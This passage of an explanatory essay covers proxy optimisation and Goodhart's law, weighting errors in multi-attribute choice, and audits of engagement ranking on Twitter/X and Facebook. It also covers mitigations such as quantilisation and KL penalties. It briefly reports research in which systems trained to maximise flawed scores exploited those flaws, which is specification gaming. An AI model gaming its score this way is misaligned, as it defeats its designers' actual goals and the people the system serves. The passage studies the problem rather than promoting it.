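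Anna's loss in this example is limited because sleep can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second result is that, for any level of true value, however low, optimising the score will eventually push true value to that level or below if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result requires that moving the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is typically because of diminishing returns. The more enjoyment Anna has, the less another unit adds or the more resources it takes.

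Without this condition, the harm isn't guaranteed. If Anna's limit were $E + R \le 10$, the feed could keep trading sleep for enjoyment one for one without changing her total. The assumption that the system can reach the maximum is also strong. A film service can choose only from its catalogue, and Anna can turn it off. The model fits better when a system controls much of what a person sees or does, or when many small recommendations add up.

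A proxy can also fail by rewarding something that matters only as a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that gives a large reward for reaching a goal and a small one for a step on the way. After reaching the goal, the system must spend a very long time in a state that earns little, so its average reward is higher if it stays at the step. A careers site might have this problem if it earned a small reward for each job advert a user read and a large one when she was hired, and she then stayed away for years.

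### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts.

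- Regressional: the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting for one also selects for the difference between them. A basketball coach who chooses players only by height will get some who are tall but can't play. The optimizer's curse belongs here.
- Extremal: optimisation moves outside the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. Enjoyment was a good guide to Anna's welfare only while she had sleep to spare.
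- Causal: the proxy and the goal occur together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. People tend to finish films they like, but playing the next episode automatically doesn't make it any better.
- Adversarial: other people game the proxy. In French-colonial Hanoi the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, according to *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018). Rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go, so that they would breed.

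*Embedded Agency* treats regressional failures as the easiest to beat, because a statistical correction like Smith and Winkler's deals with them. The correction works even for the power-law films, where it would rank a film scoring 2 above one scoring 100. But the designer would have to know how heavy the tail was, and past data are least likely to contain the most extreme errors. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the relationship between proxy and goal can change sharply, with little warning.

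### A recommender that counts choices but not their value

An engagement score can also fail because it records whether people choose something but not how much they value it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, by Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, models this problem. On each visit, a service shows a user two items, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 point to everyone. Niche items are worth $(1-p)/p$ points to a small share $p$ of users and −1 to everyone else. If $p$ is 1%, for example, those users value niche items at 99 points. These values are averages, and each item's value varies randomly around them.

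When $p$ is small enough, the service gets the most engagement by never showing anyone a niche item. Users shown two popular items already choose one of them 84% of the time. Identifying a niche lover can raise that person's rate by at most 16 percentage points, and it requires showing everyone else items they dislike. The benefit to the niche lover may be huge, but the engagement score doesn't measure it.

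Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that first shows one item of each kind, then switches to popular items once a user's choices suggest that they aren't a niche lover. The change depends on how much weight the service gives to future visits, expressed as a discount factor between 0 and 1.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in user value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
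| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient service could therefore raise average value by half while losing almost no engagement, and without measuring value. Policies with engagement scores at or near the maximum can differ greatly in how much they benefit users.

The size of the gain depends on an extreme assumption, though. As niche lovers become rarer in the model, each one values niche items more, so almost all of the 50% gain goes to a tiny group. If the 1% of niche lovers valued these items at 5 points instead of 99, the long-run gain in average value would be under 2%, although niche lovers would still get more than twice as much value as before. Besbes and colleagues also simulated a service that didn't know people's tastes in advance, using a different spread of niche values. When few users liked niche items, the mixed policy again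 gained much more in value than it lost in engagement. Their model leaves out boredom and changing tastes.

### Ways to limit the damage

One way to limit the harm is to search less. In the power-law example, a minimum score of 2 works better than any higher one in the table, and Anna's feed should stop when her enjoyment reaches 7.07. But the designer can find these stopping points only with evidence of true value other than the score. And if the errors are normally distributed, comparing ten films instead of 1,000 loses more than half of the value the viewer could have had.

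Developers of chatbots often use a softer limit, which penalises a model for departing from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the original scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme scores are not so rare. A system could raise its average score by about 10 points, with hardly any change in true value, by choosing something that scores 10,000 once in every thousand choices and otherwise behaving as before. The penalty is small because such scores were not so rare to begin with. It shrinks towards zero as the scores get more extreme and the choices rarer.

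Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, which MIRI, her research institute, summarises in *New paper* (2015). The system starts from a base distribution, such as the suggestions a human editor might make, ranks these by score and picks at random from the top share $q$. No option is then more than $1/q$ times as likely to be chosen as it was under the editor, so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the editor's.

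Suppose one in 1,000 of the editor's suggestions does 100 points of harm, and the score mistakenly ranks it first. The editor's suggestions do 0.1 points of harm on average. A system that picks at random from the top 10% does 1 point on average, while one that always takes the highest score does 100. When errors are harmless, though, picking from the top 10% gives worse results than taking the highest score. With independent normal values and errors, a random pick from the top 10% is worth 1.24 on average, compared with 2.29 for the highest-scoring of 1,000.

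The guarantee assumes that the base distribution is reasonably safe. It also weakens over repeated choices. If a system makes ten choices in a row, each from the top 10%, a particular harmful sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely as it would be if the editor made the choices.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds that quantilisation gives the best guarantee when the score can underestimate performance by only a limited amount but can overestimate it by any amount. If overestimates are limited instead, either copying the demonstrations or maximising the score has a better guarantee. Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. They did better than systems trained to maximise the score, which exploited its flaws every time. They clearly beat plain imitation on one task but did somewhat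 worse on the other two.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy as circumstances change. At each step, the designer chooses the attributes for the proxy that currently add the most value for the resources they use. When Anna has 2.8 points of enjoyment and 9.6 of sleep, a small amount of her budget adds more than three times as much value if it goes to enjoyment, so the designer should choose enjoyment. When both are at 7.07, that amount adds the same value to either, and the designer should stop.

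This works only if the system doesn't waste resources. If it could cause a large loss of sleep for a tiny gain in enjoyment, the safest policy would be to switch it off immediately. The designer also has to know what matters most at each point and check often enough that the system can't go far wrong between checks. The system must also not interfere with the updates.

The remaining proposal forbids the system from changing the attributes that the score omits. Any increase in the score is then a real gain, provided the score values the named attributes correctly. But this restriction can prevent improvement. If Anna's sleep is fixed at 9.6, she cannot get more than 2.8 points of enjoyment, although she would gladly trade some sleep for a good film. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two methods can reach the best possible state. The designer repeatedly names the attributes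 that add the most and the least value for the resources they use, and the system holds all the others constant.

To hold attributes constant, a designer has to know what they are, but attributes are often missing from the score because nobody thought of them or could measure them. A feed that had to leave Anna's sleep unchanged would need a way to measure it, and a designer who had that measure could have included sleep in the score.

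## How much do wrong weights cost when good options trade off?

A score that includes everything a person values, all measured correctly, can still rank a poor option first because its weights are wrong. Much of the evidence that wrong weights do little harm came from predictions based on attributes that tend to rise together, such as exam scores and grade averages. In 1978 McClelland accepted the mathematics behind this evidence but denied that it applied to choices. People mostly need help choosing when more of one good thing means less of another.

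### Why the best options trade off

Someone choosing how to get to work may want a cheap, quick journey, but walking is slow and driving is expensive. Such trade-offs are common, and McClelland argues that they appear even when attributes rise together across the full set of options. For example, an admissions committee doesn't need weights to prefer an applicant with an exam score of 700 and a grade average of 3.8 to one with a score of 400 and an average of 2.5. It needs weights only to choose among nondominated applicants. Of any two such applicants, the one with the higher exam score must have the lower grades, or that applicant would dominate the other.

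Quality and low cost had a correlation of −.87 among eight nondominated cars in Newman's data. McClelland expects the correlation between attributes to be between −.7 and −1 in most choices with two attributes.

He also gives a formula for how well a score with the wrong weights tracks true value. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two standardised attributes. Suppose their true weights are $w$ and $1-w$, but the score uses $\hat w$ and $1-\hat w$. Then

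$$\operatorname{corr}(V, U) = \frac{1 - (w + \hat w - 2w\hat w)(1-\rho)}{\sqrt{[1 - 2w(1-w)(1-\rho)]\,[1 - 2\hat w(1-\hat w)(1-\rho)]}}.$$

The numerator is the covariance of the score and the true value, and the two brackets are their variances. For equal weights, $\hat w = \tfrac12$ and the formula reduces to

$$\operatorname{corr}(V, U) = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2\,[1 - 2w(1-w)(1-\rho)]}}.$$

The table applies this to true weights of .75 and .25.

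| Correlation between the attributes | Correlation of equal-weight scores with true value | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| .50 | .96 | 92% |
| 0 | .89 | 80% |
| −.50 | .76 | 57% |
| −.75 | .60 | 36% |
| −.93 | .35 | 12% |

When $\rho$ is close to −1, an option that scores higher on one attribute scores lower on the other by nearly the same amount, so the equal-weight totals are almost all the same. The true values still differ a lot because the first attribute counts three times as much as the second.

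### How a poor score can make a fairly good choice

For choices, McClelland preferred to measure the share of the attainable value that a person gets:

$$\frac{U(\hat a)}{U(a^*)} = 1 - \frac{L}{U(a^*)}.$$

A share of 90% means the selection loss is 10% of the best option's value. The share depends on where zero is set. McClelland scales each attribute from 0 for the lowest level among the available options to 1 for the highest.

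Suppose the nondominated options lie along a quarter-circle, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$, and the true weights are again .75 and .25.

| Weights used | Option selected | True value | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| .75 and .25 | (.95, .32) | .79 | 100% |
| .50 and .50 | (.71, .71) | .71 | 89% |
| .25 and .75 | (.32, .95) | .47 | 60% |

Reversing the weights loses 40% of the value, while equal weights lose only about a tenth. (McClelland reports that equal weights keep 90% because he divides rounded figures.) Yet the equal-weight scores explain only 12.4% of the variance in true value among these options. That figure applies when more of the options lie near the middle of the arc. Spacing them evenly raises it to about 15%.

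The choice is so much better than the scores because most of the scoring errors don't affect it. For example, equal weights give the same score to (.95, .32) and (.32, .95), although their true values are .79 and .47. Errors like this greatly weaken the correlation, but they don't change the choice, because the balanced option gets the top score. That option is equally good on both attributes, so it is worth .71 whatever the true weights are. No option can be worth more than 1, so choosing by equal weights always yields at least 71% of the maximum.

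Correlation is also a better guide than the 12.4% suggests when calculated over all the options, including the dominated ones. If the two attributes are uncorrelated and normally distributed, equal-weight scores have a correlation of .89 with true value. On average, the option with the highest score then provides 89% of the best option's improvement over a typical option. Leaving out the dominated options would lower the correlation without changing the choice. Dawes's measure therefore works in this case, though not for every set of options.

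### The shape of the trade-off

The loss from using wrong weights depends on how sharply the attributes trade off. McClelland represents this with a family of curves, $x_1^a + x_2^a = 1$. When $a = 1$, the curve is a straight line, and each gain on one attribute means an equal loss on the other. As $a$ increases, the curve bulges outward. At $a = 8$, one option scores .92 out of a possible 1 on both attributes, so choosing it sacrifices little on either.

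His formula gives these shares of the maximum when the true weights are .75 and .25.

| Trade-off | Equal weights | Weights of 2 and 1 | First attribute only | Reversed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe ($a = 1.1$) | 71% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Moderate ($a = 2$) | 89% | 99% | 95% | 60% |
| Milder ($a = 3$) | 94% | 99% | 89% | 76% |
| Weak ($a = 8$) | 98% | over 99% | 80% | 92% |

Equal weights always select the balanced option, which is worth $2^{-1/a}$ whatever the true weights are. Ignoring the less important attribute selects the option (1, 0), which is worth $w$. Ignoring that attribute is therefore better than equal weighting whenever $w$ exceeds $2^{-1/a}$, which is .53 for a severe trade-off, .71 for a moderate one and .92 for a weak one.

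McClelland thinks moderate trade-offs are probably the most common in practice. Accurate weights help most with these trade-offs, though the weights needn't be very accurate. At $a = 2$, if an attribute's true weight is .25, any estimate between .1 and .4 obtains at least 95% of the maximum.

Equal weights can perform worse as attributes are added. Suppose one attribute deserves half of the total weight and the others share the rest equally. On the many-attribute version of the $a = 2$ curve, equal weights obtain 87% of the maximum with four attributes and 66% with eight. In the worst case, equal weights may give every option the same score, leaving no basis for a choice. McClelland describes a Massachusetts school board that had six ways to divide a fixed budget among language arts, mathematics, science and social studies. If every dollar counts the same, all six have the same total.

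But McClelland's claim that the attributes of nondominated options are negatively correlated weakens as the number of attributes grows. With 11 independent attributes, the chance that one option beats another on all of them is 1 in 2,048. A set of 24 such options will usually contain no dominated option, so removing dominated options usually changes nothing and the correlations stay near zero. His smooth curves also assume options all along the frontier, which a short list of real options can't provide.

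### The Denver police bullet

The best-known success of equal weights illustrates both sides of the argument. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard round-nosed handgun bullet, which they argued too often left people able to return fire. Their chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. Its supporters said it flattened on impact, penetrated less and was less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that it was an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet and would cause far worse injuries. Both sides turned to ballistics experts for support and argued for or against particular bullets rather than about what a bullet should do.

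According to an account that Dawes quotes, Hammond and Adelman separated questions of fact from questions of value. They first learned from the policymakers that three things mattered in a bullet: the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire, the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. They then had ballistics experts rate each bullet on all three, which didn't require the experts to take a view on policy.

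The ratings showed that a more effective bullet need not be more dangerous. Stopping effectiveness was closely related to the width of the entry wound, while injury and harm to bystanders were closely related to penetration. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each consideration should count, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. Using these, they identified a bullet that was more effective than the standard one and less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the chief's hollow-point. The city council and all the other parties accepted it.

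Dawes concluded from the case that the important steps are choosing the right variables and then adding them up. He pointed out that only eight bullets were nondominated on effectiveness and harm, so any reasonable weighting would have picked one of those eight.

McClelland's analysis of the same ratings was less reassuring. He used two attributes, stopping effectiveness and avoiding fatal injury, and found that only three of the 80 bullets could rank first under a weighted sum, whatever the weights.

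| Bullet | Stopping effectiveness | Avoiding fatal injury | Wins when the weight on stopping is |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | below .33 |
| Second | .28 | .86 | between .33 and .54 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | above .54 |

A bullet can be nondominated and still never have the highest weighted sum. For example, one at (.5, .4) would beat each of these three on one attribute, but some mixture of the second and third would beat it on both, so no weights would select it. Someone who insisted on a minimum level of both attributes might still prefer it, and a weighted sum can't represent that preference.

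Equal weights select the second bullet. If the true weight on stopping effectiveness is .7, the third bullet is worth .7 and the second is worth .7 × .28 + .3 × .86 = .45, or 65% of the attainable value. For someone who cares only about stopping effectiveness, the share falls to 28%. But if the true weight is below .6, equal weights obtain at least 85%.

It also isn't clear what "equal" weights means here. Hammond and Adelman weighted three considerations equally, which gave stopping effectiveness about a third of the weight, but the other two were nearly identical in the ratings. McClelland's version gives stopping effectiveness half. On his scale, the first and second bullets tie at a weight of exactly one third, so listing harm to bystanders separately could determine which bullet ranks first.

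None of this shows that Denver chose badly. The new bullet was better than the standard one on all three considerations, so it was an improvement whatever the weights. A compromise also made sense for people who disagreed about the weights, since each of the two extreme bullets scored zero on something one side cared about. But most of the credit belongs to identifying and measuring the considerations, rather than to weighting them equally.

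### Ranking the attributes

Designers who don't know the exact weights may still be able to learn which attributes matter most. Newman scored 24 cars on the Automobile Club of Southern California's 11 attributes, first with the club's weights and then with equal weights. The car that ranked first under equal weights scored 59 points under the club's weights, 13% below the best car's 68. McClelland reports that rank weights, which run from 11 for the most important attribute down to 1 for the least, selected the best car. This is only one case, and it treats the club's weights as the true ones, although individual drivers may have wanted something different.

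A second method, which Edwards and Barron built into a practical decision procedure, uses rank order centroid weights. With $K$ attributes, the weight of the one ranked $r$ is

$$w_r = \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{r+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}\right),$$

a formula that *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information* (2024) derives as a special case of a more general method. These weights are the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking, if each set is equally likely. For three attributes they are .61, .28 and .11, and for two they are .75 and .25.

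On the quarter-circle, equal weights obtain 88% of the maximum on average and 71% at worst, across all true weights that fit the ranking of the two attributes. Centroid weights obtain 97% and 89%. Knowing which attribute matters more therefore removes over three quarters of the average loss from equal weights.

The weights still have to rank the attributes correctly, though. In the Denver example, weights of .67 and .33 obtain at least 88% of the maximum when the larger weight is on the more important attribute. If the true weight on stopping effectiveness is .4 and the designer uses .6, they obtain 64% of the maximum.

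People can also give a ranking that doesn't fit the available options. A buyer may say that safety matters more than price. But if all the cars on her list are about equally safe and their prices differ by £10,000, price should have more weight in this choice. It is more useful to ask whether she would prefer the gain in safety between the least safe car on the list and the safest, or the saving between the most expensive and the cheapest.

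### Voting advice tools

Voting advice tools use a proxy for voters' preferences in a choice where trade-offs are hard to avoid, since few parties agree with a voter on everything. They ask people for their views on a series of policy statements, then show them the parties or candidates that match best. In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) used answers from users of StemWijzer, a popular Dutch tool, to test other ways of calculating the match. A majority of users would have received different advice if the tool had used a different spatial model to compare their positions with those of the parties.

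One model for matching voters to parties picks the party whose answers are closest to the voter's, while another favours parties that argue strongly for the voter's side. *Matching voters to parties* finds that voting advice tools mostly use the first model, with some elements of the second. A designer can't settle which to use by choosing better weights, because the two models define a good match differently. StemWijzer avoids part of the problem by letting people answer only "agree", "disagree" or "neither". Its *Frequently asked questions* explains that slight agreement doesn't matter, since democratic votes are for or against a proposal.

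The formula used to compute a score may matter more than the weights in it. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) used data from Smartvote, a Swiss tool that lets voters mark some questions as more important. Changing the matching formula altered how often a party appeared among the top recommendations by up to 105%. Changing the importance weights altered it by only about 15%, even though one version counted an important question ten times instead of twice. The small effect of the weights is consistent with a flat maximum, although totals for whole parties can hide changes that cancel out between voters.

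Even the numbers assigned to the answers affect the match. A Danish tool, the *Kandidattest*, treats the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" as equal to the step from "neutral" to "agree". Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Distances*, varied the size of the first step, $\alpha$, while keeping the second at 1.

Suppose a voter agrees with three statements. One candidate strongly agrees with all three, which puts them at a distance of $3\alpha$ from the voter. Another agrees with two and disagrees with the third, which gives a distance of 2. The second candidate is the better match when $\alpha = 1$, but the first is better when $\alpha = 0.5$.

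Knudsen and colleagues ran the test on 858 real candidates and 10,000 simulated voters, whom they created by randomly altering candidates' answers. Doubling $\alpha$ changed the top candidate for 37.7% of these voters and the top party for 21.9%, counting new or broken ties as changes. Small values of $\alpha$ favoured candidates with strong positions, and large values favoured moderates.

Wrong weights can change a recommendation without making it much worse. In the Denver example, someone whose true weight on stopping effectiveness is .55 should choose the third bullet, but the second would be worth over 98% as much to them. Many of the voters whose match changed may likewise have been nearly indifferent. For the parties, however, small changes in the same direction can add up. Knudsen and colleagues combined their results with surveys of how voters use the advice and estimated that changing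 $\alpha$ could move between 4 and 13 of Denmark's 175 seats.

### When rough weights are safe

Rough weights are safest when some option scores well on nearly every attribute, because most sensible weights will select it or something close to it. A large catalogue helps, since it is more likely to contain a film that is funny, well acted and the right length. Rough weights also do well when no attribute matters far more than the others, or when the designer at least knows which ones matter most.

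Wrong weights are most dangerous when there are only a few options, each very good on one attribute and very bad on another, and the designer doesn't know which attribute the person cares about. The three Denver bullets are an example, and the choice of treatment for localised prostate cancer comes close. When the trade-off is this sharp, asking a patient whether he would give up more to avoid the cancer spreading or to avoid the side effects may be enough to prevent the worst mistakes.

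## Do users endorse what engagement ranking shows them?

Social media companies can also show people posts and ask whether they want to see more like them. If engagement is a good proxy for what people value, the posts that score highest on engagement should do well in such a survey. When researchers tried this on Twitter in 2023, the posts Twitter selected did slightly better overall than posts from an unranked feed, but the political posts it selected did worse.

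### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two versions of the Twitter home page from 806 American users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

1. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had picked for the user, and covered the page so that the user couldn't read them yet.
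2. The researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed.
3. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the user about each tweet: which emotions its author expressed, which emotions it caused, and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also asked about its leaning, whether it was hostile to the author's political opponents, and how the user now felt about each side.

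Users took part 1,730 times across four waves, at most once per wave, according to an earlier version of the paper. Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they couldn't pick the most striking comparisons afterwards.

The second set of tweets controls for people's choices about whom to follow. Someone who follows angry politicians will find angry tweets in both sets, so only the ranking can explain why one set is angrier than the other.

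| What users reported | Engagement timeline compared with chronological, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Author expressed anger | +0.47 |
| Author expressed anxiety | +0.23 |
| Author expressed sadness | +0.22 |
| Tweet was partisan | +0.24 |
| Tweet was hostile to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader felt angry | +0.27 |
| Reader felt happy | +0.12 |
| Reader felt better about their own side | +0.08 |
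| Reader felt better about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

If two groups have bell-shaped scores and differ by 0.47 standard deviations, a random item from the higher group outscores a random item from the lower group 63% of the time. With a difference of 0.06, it does so 52% of the time, barely more often than chance. The ranking therefore changed the tone of the timeline far more than it changed how much people wanted to read it. Among political tweets alone, expressed anger rose by 0.75 standard deviations.

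Some results favor engagement ranking. Users preferred its tweets overall, if only slightly, and they felt happier as well as angrier. Twitter's own experiments had also shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement timeline. But the alternative was just the latest tweets from accounts people followed, and a system that had learned from everything its users clicked might have beaten that by more than 0.06.

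Engagement ranking is harder to defend for political tweets. People engaged with Twitter more when it ranked their tweets by engagement, but said they would have preferred the political tweets from the unranked timeline. More click data can't correct this kind of systematic error.

The audit has some weaknesses. Rating twenty tweets one by one is not much like scrolling past them, and people may have tired of the questions. The volunteers were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey and more likely to be Democrats. Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, judge the tweets' emotions and politics, and its answers showed the same pattern as the readers'. This strengthens the findings about tone but not those about what users wanted to see, which only the users could report.

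### A timeline built from what users said

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third timeline. They scored a tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want to see them. They then took the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty, breaking ties at random.

The new timeline was bound to do best on stated preferences, but it also contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets than the engagement timeline.

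Most of the political improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their opponents. The new timeline had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the opponents as the engagement timeline. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two timelines. A company that ranked by such answers might give people calmer feeds that also confirmed more of what they already believed.

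The small pool of tweets may account for part of this. Half of it came from the engagement ranking, so it may have held few civil tweets from the other side for users to approve of. Milli and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to break ties in favor of less hostile tweets. Ties are common because there are only three possible scores. If a user says yes to fourteen tweets and the system has to drop four, it can drop the hostile ones first without lowering the total score. This greatly reduced hostility without giving people more tweets from their own side.

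### X's ranking since 2023

Twitter, now called X, has since replaced the system that Milli and colleagues audited. In January 2026 the company released code for a new one, built on the same technology as Grok, xAI's language model. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the engineers removed every hand-designed feature and most rules of thumb. The model instead learns from each user's history of likes, replies and shares.

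The new system still targets engagement, though. Its documentation, xAI's *x-algorithm*, describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. Predicting more accurately whether Anna will reply to a post doesn't show any better whether she is glad to have seen it. The new system could show people more or less anger than the old one did, so the audit's figures can't be applied to it.

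A study from the period between the two systems suggests why engagement and stated preferences differed. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024, along with their answers to a questionnaire about their values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), posts from accounts that people followed tended to reflect their values, while posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values.

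Replies seem to be the main reason for the mismatch. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the algorithm appeared to learn more from replies than from other engagement. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, and the researchers couldn't determine why. The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch.

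However, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, more or less confirmed it in August 2026, when he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait" and that the company had known about it. X responded by multiplying the reply predictor by 15 when the post came from a friend, which he said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. This is a company's claim about its own product, and X didn't answer 404 Media's questions.

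In the example of the three posts in Anna's feed, a reply had a weight of 5. Under this change, a reply to a friend would count 15 times as much, for a weight of 75. Anna has a 4% chance of replying to her friend's holiday photo, so its score would rise from .60 to 3.40. The political argument would stay at .82 and drop from first place to second.

### Facebook's points for anger

Facebook had faced the same difficulty several years earlier. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over passive reading and watching. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. This goal was close to what critics of engagement ranking ask for, but the company still had to express it as a set of weights.

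Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe Facebook's scoring scheme in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents they obtained. A like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30, so a post with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while one with ten likes and five long, furious comments would earn 160. Facebook's researchers warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

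*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) traces how Facebook changed the weight its ranking gave to the "angry" reaction. From 2017, an angry reaction counted as much as five likes. Facebook cut this to four in 2018 and to zero in September 2020. By then, its data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

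People clicked the angry emoji 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so even at five points each, angry reactions added only about 3% as many points as likes did. But a rare signal can decide which posts rank highest if it is concentrated on a few of them. When Facebook cut the angry emoji's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity didn't change.

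This fits what Dawes and Wainer found about weights. If reactions are good evidence that people value a post, it makes little difference whether a reaction counts as three likes or five. But giving anger a positive weight may have meant counting it in the wrong direction, which does far more damage. The documents don't show that every angry click was a complaint about the post, since someone may be angry about a real injustice and glad to have learned of it.

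### Experiments that re-rank live feeds

Researchers can now test a different ranking without the platform's permission. A browser extension can intercept posts before they reach a user's screen, have a language model label them, and reorder them.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Science published the final version in November 2025. After three days with unaltered feeds, the extension spent a week moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes far down one group's feeds and adding more of them to another group's. Each group had its own control group.

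People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In surveys inside the feed, reported anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the first group and rose by about 5 in the second. Yet 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so a ranking can make people angrier without their realising it.

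It is unclear how much showing people fewer hostile posts reduces engagement, if at all. In the results that Piccardi and colleagues released in November 2024, the changes in visits, time spent, likes and reshares were all too small to distinguish from chance. But people who saw fewer hostile posts had a reshare rate of 0.46%, against 0.74% in their control group, and a like rate of 4.15%, against 4.96%. Those differences, if real, would be falls of 38% and 16%. Piccardi and colleagues expect any true effect to be small, but their experiment couldn't rule out a loss that a company would care about.

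A larger experiment measured time on each platform and also asked people about their experience. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Some kept the normal ranking, and the others had one of five alternatives.

- The first moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
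- The second did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- "Diverse Approval" replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- "Add News" inserted stories from 95 credible sources of varied politics, on topics that matched the user's interests.

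On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how people felt about the two parties by 1.5 degrees. Among American partisans, that gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction reverses about two and a half years of change. The combined index of polarization fell by only 0.027 standard deviations, which is hard to distinguish from chance when a study tests ten outcomes. The direction does match what Piccardi and colleagues found.

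Daily time fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. If X had already been showing people what kept them there longest, an outsider's extension shouldn't have been able to increase their time. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform may not have to give up engagement to do something better for society.

But users reported slightly worse experiences on social media with the new feeds, by 0.038 standard deviations. "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes" caused most of the decline, perhaps because bad news is unpleasant or because these rankings removed posts people valued. "Add News" was also one of the two rankings that clearly reduced polarization. The other promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and it didn't make people's experience significantly worse.

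The "Add News" feed, which had more news from credible sources, seems to have made people less hostile to their opponents but also a little less happy with their feeds. This complicates the case against engagement ranking, because critics often treat what users would endorse and what is good for society as the same thing. If the true value of a post is its value to the user, "Add News" may have been a worse proxy than engagement.

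Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the feeds X itself offered in 2023 in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They paid users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching feeds in either direction had no significant effect on hostility between the parties, although moving to the algorithmic feed made some political opinions more conservative.

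About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default. Of those in this group who switched to the algorithmic feed, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who did not switch. Many in this group had presumably chosen the chronological feed deliberately, yet the algorithmic feed increased their use. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on their life satisfaction, so the extra use is weak evidence about whether they were better off.

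### Surveys, quality ratings and user controls

Companies can add survey answers to the engagement score. They can train a model to predict how people who didn't take the survey would answer it, as YouTube does for valued watchtime, and then give that prediction its own weight in the score.

Suppose a model estimates a .30 probability that Anna would say she wants more posts like the political argument, .70 for the holiday photo and .60 for the recipe. Adding these predictions to the original scores with a weight of 1 raises the argument from .82 to 1.12, the photo from .60 to 1.30 and the recipe from .55 to 1.15. The argument falls from first place to last, even though its likes, replies and shares count as much as before.

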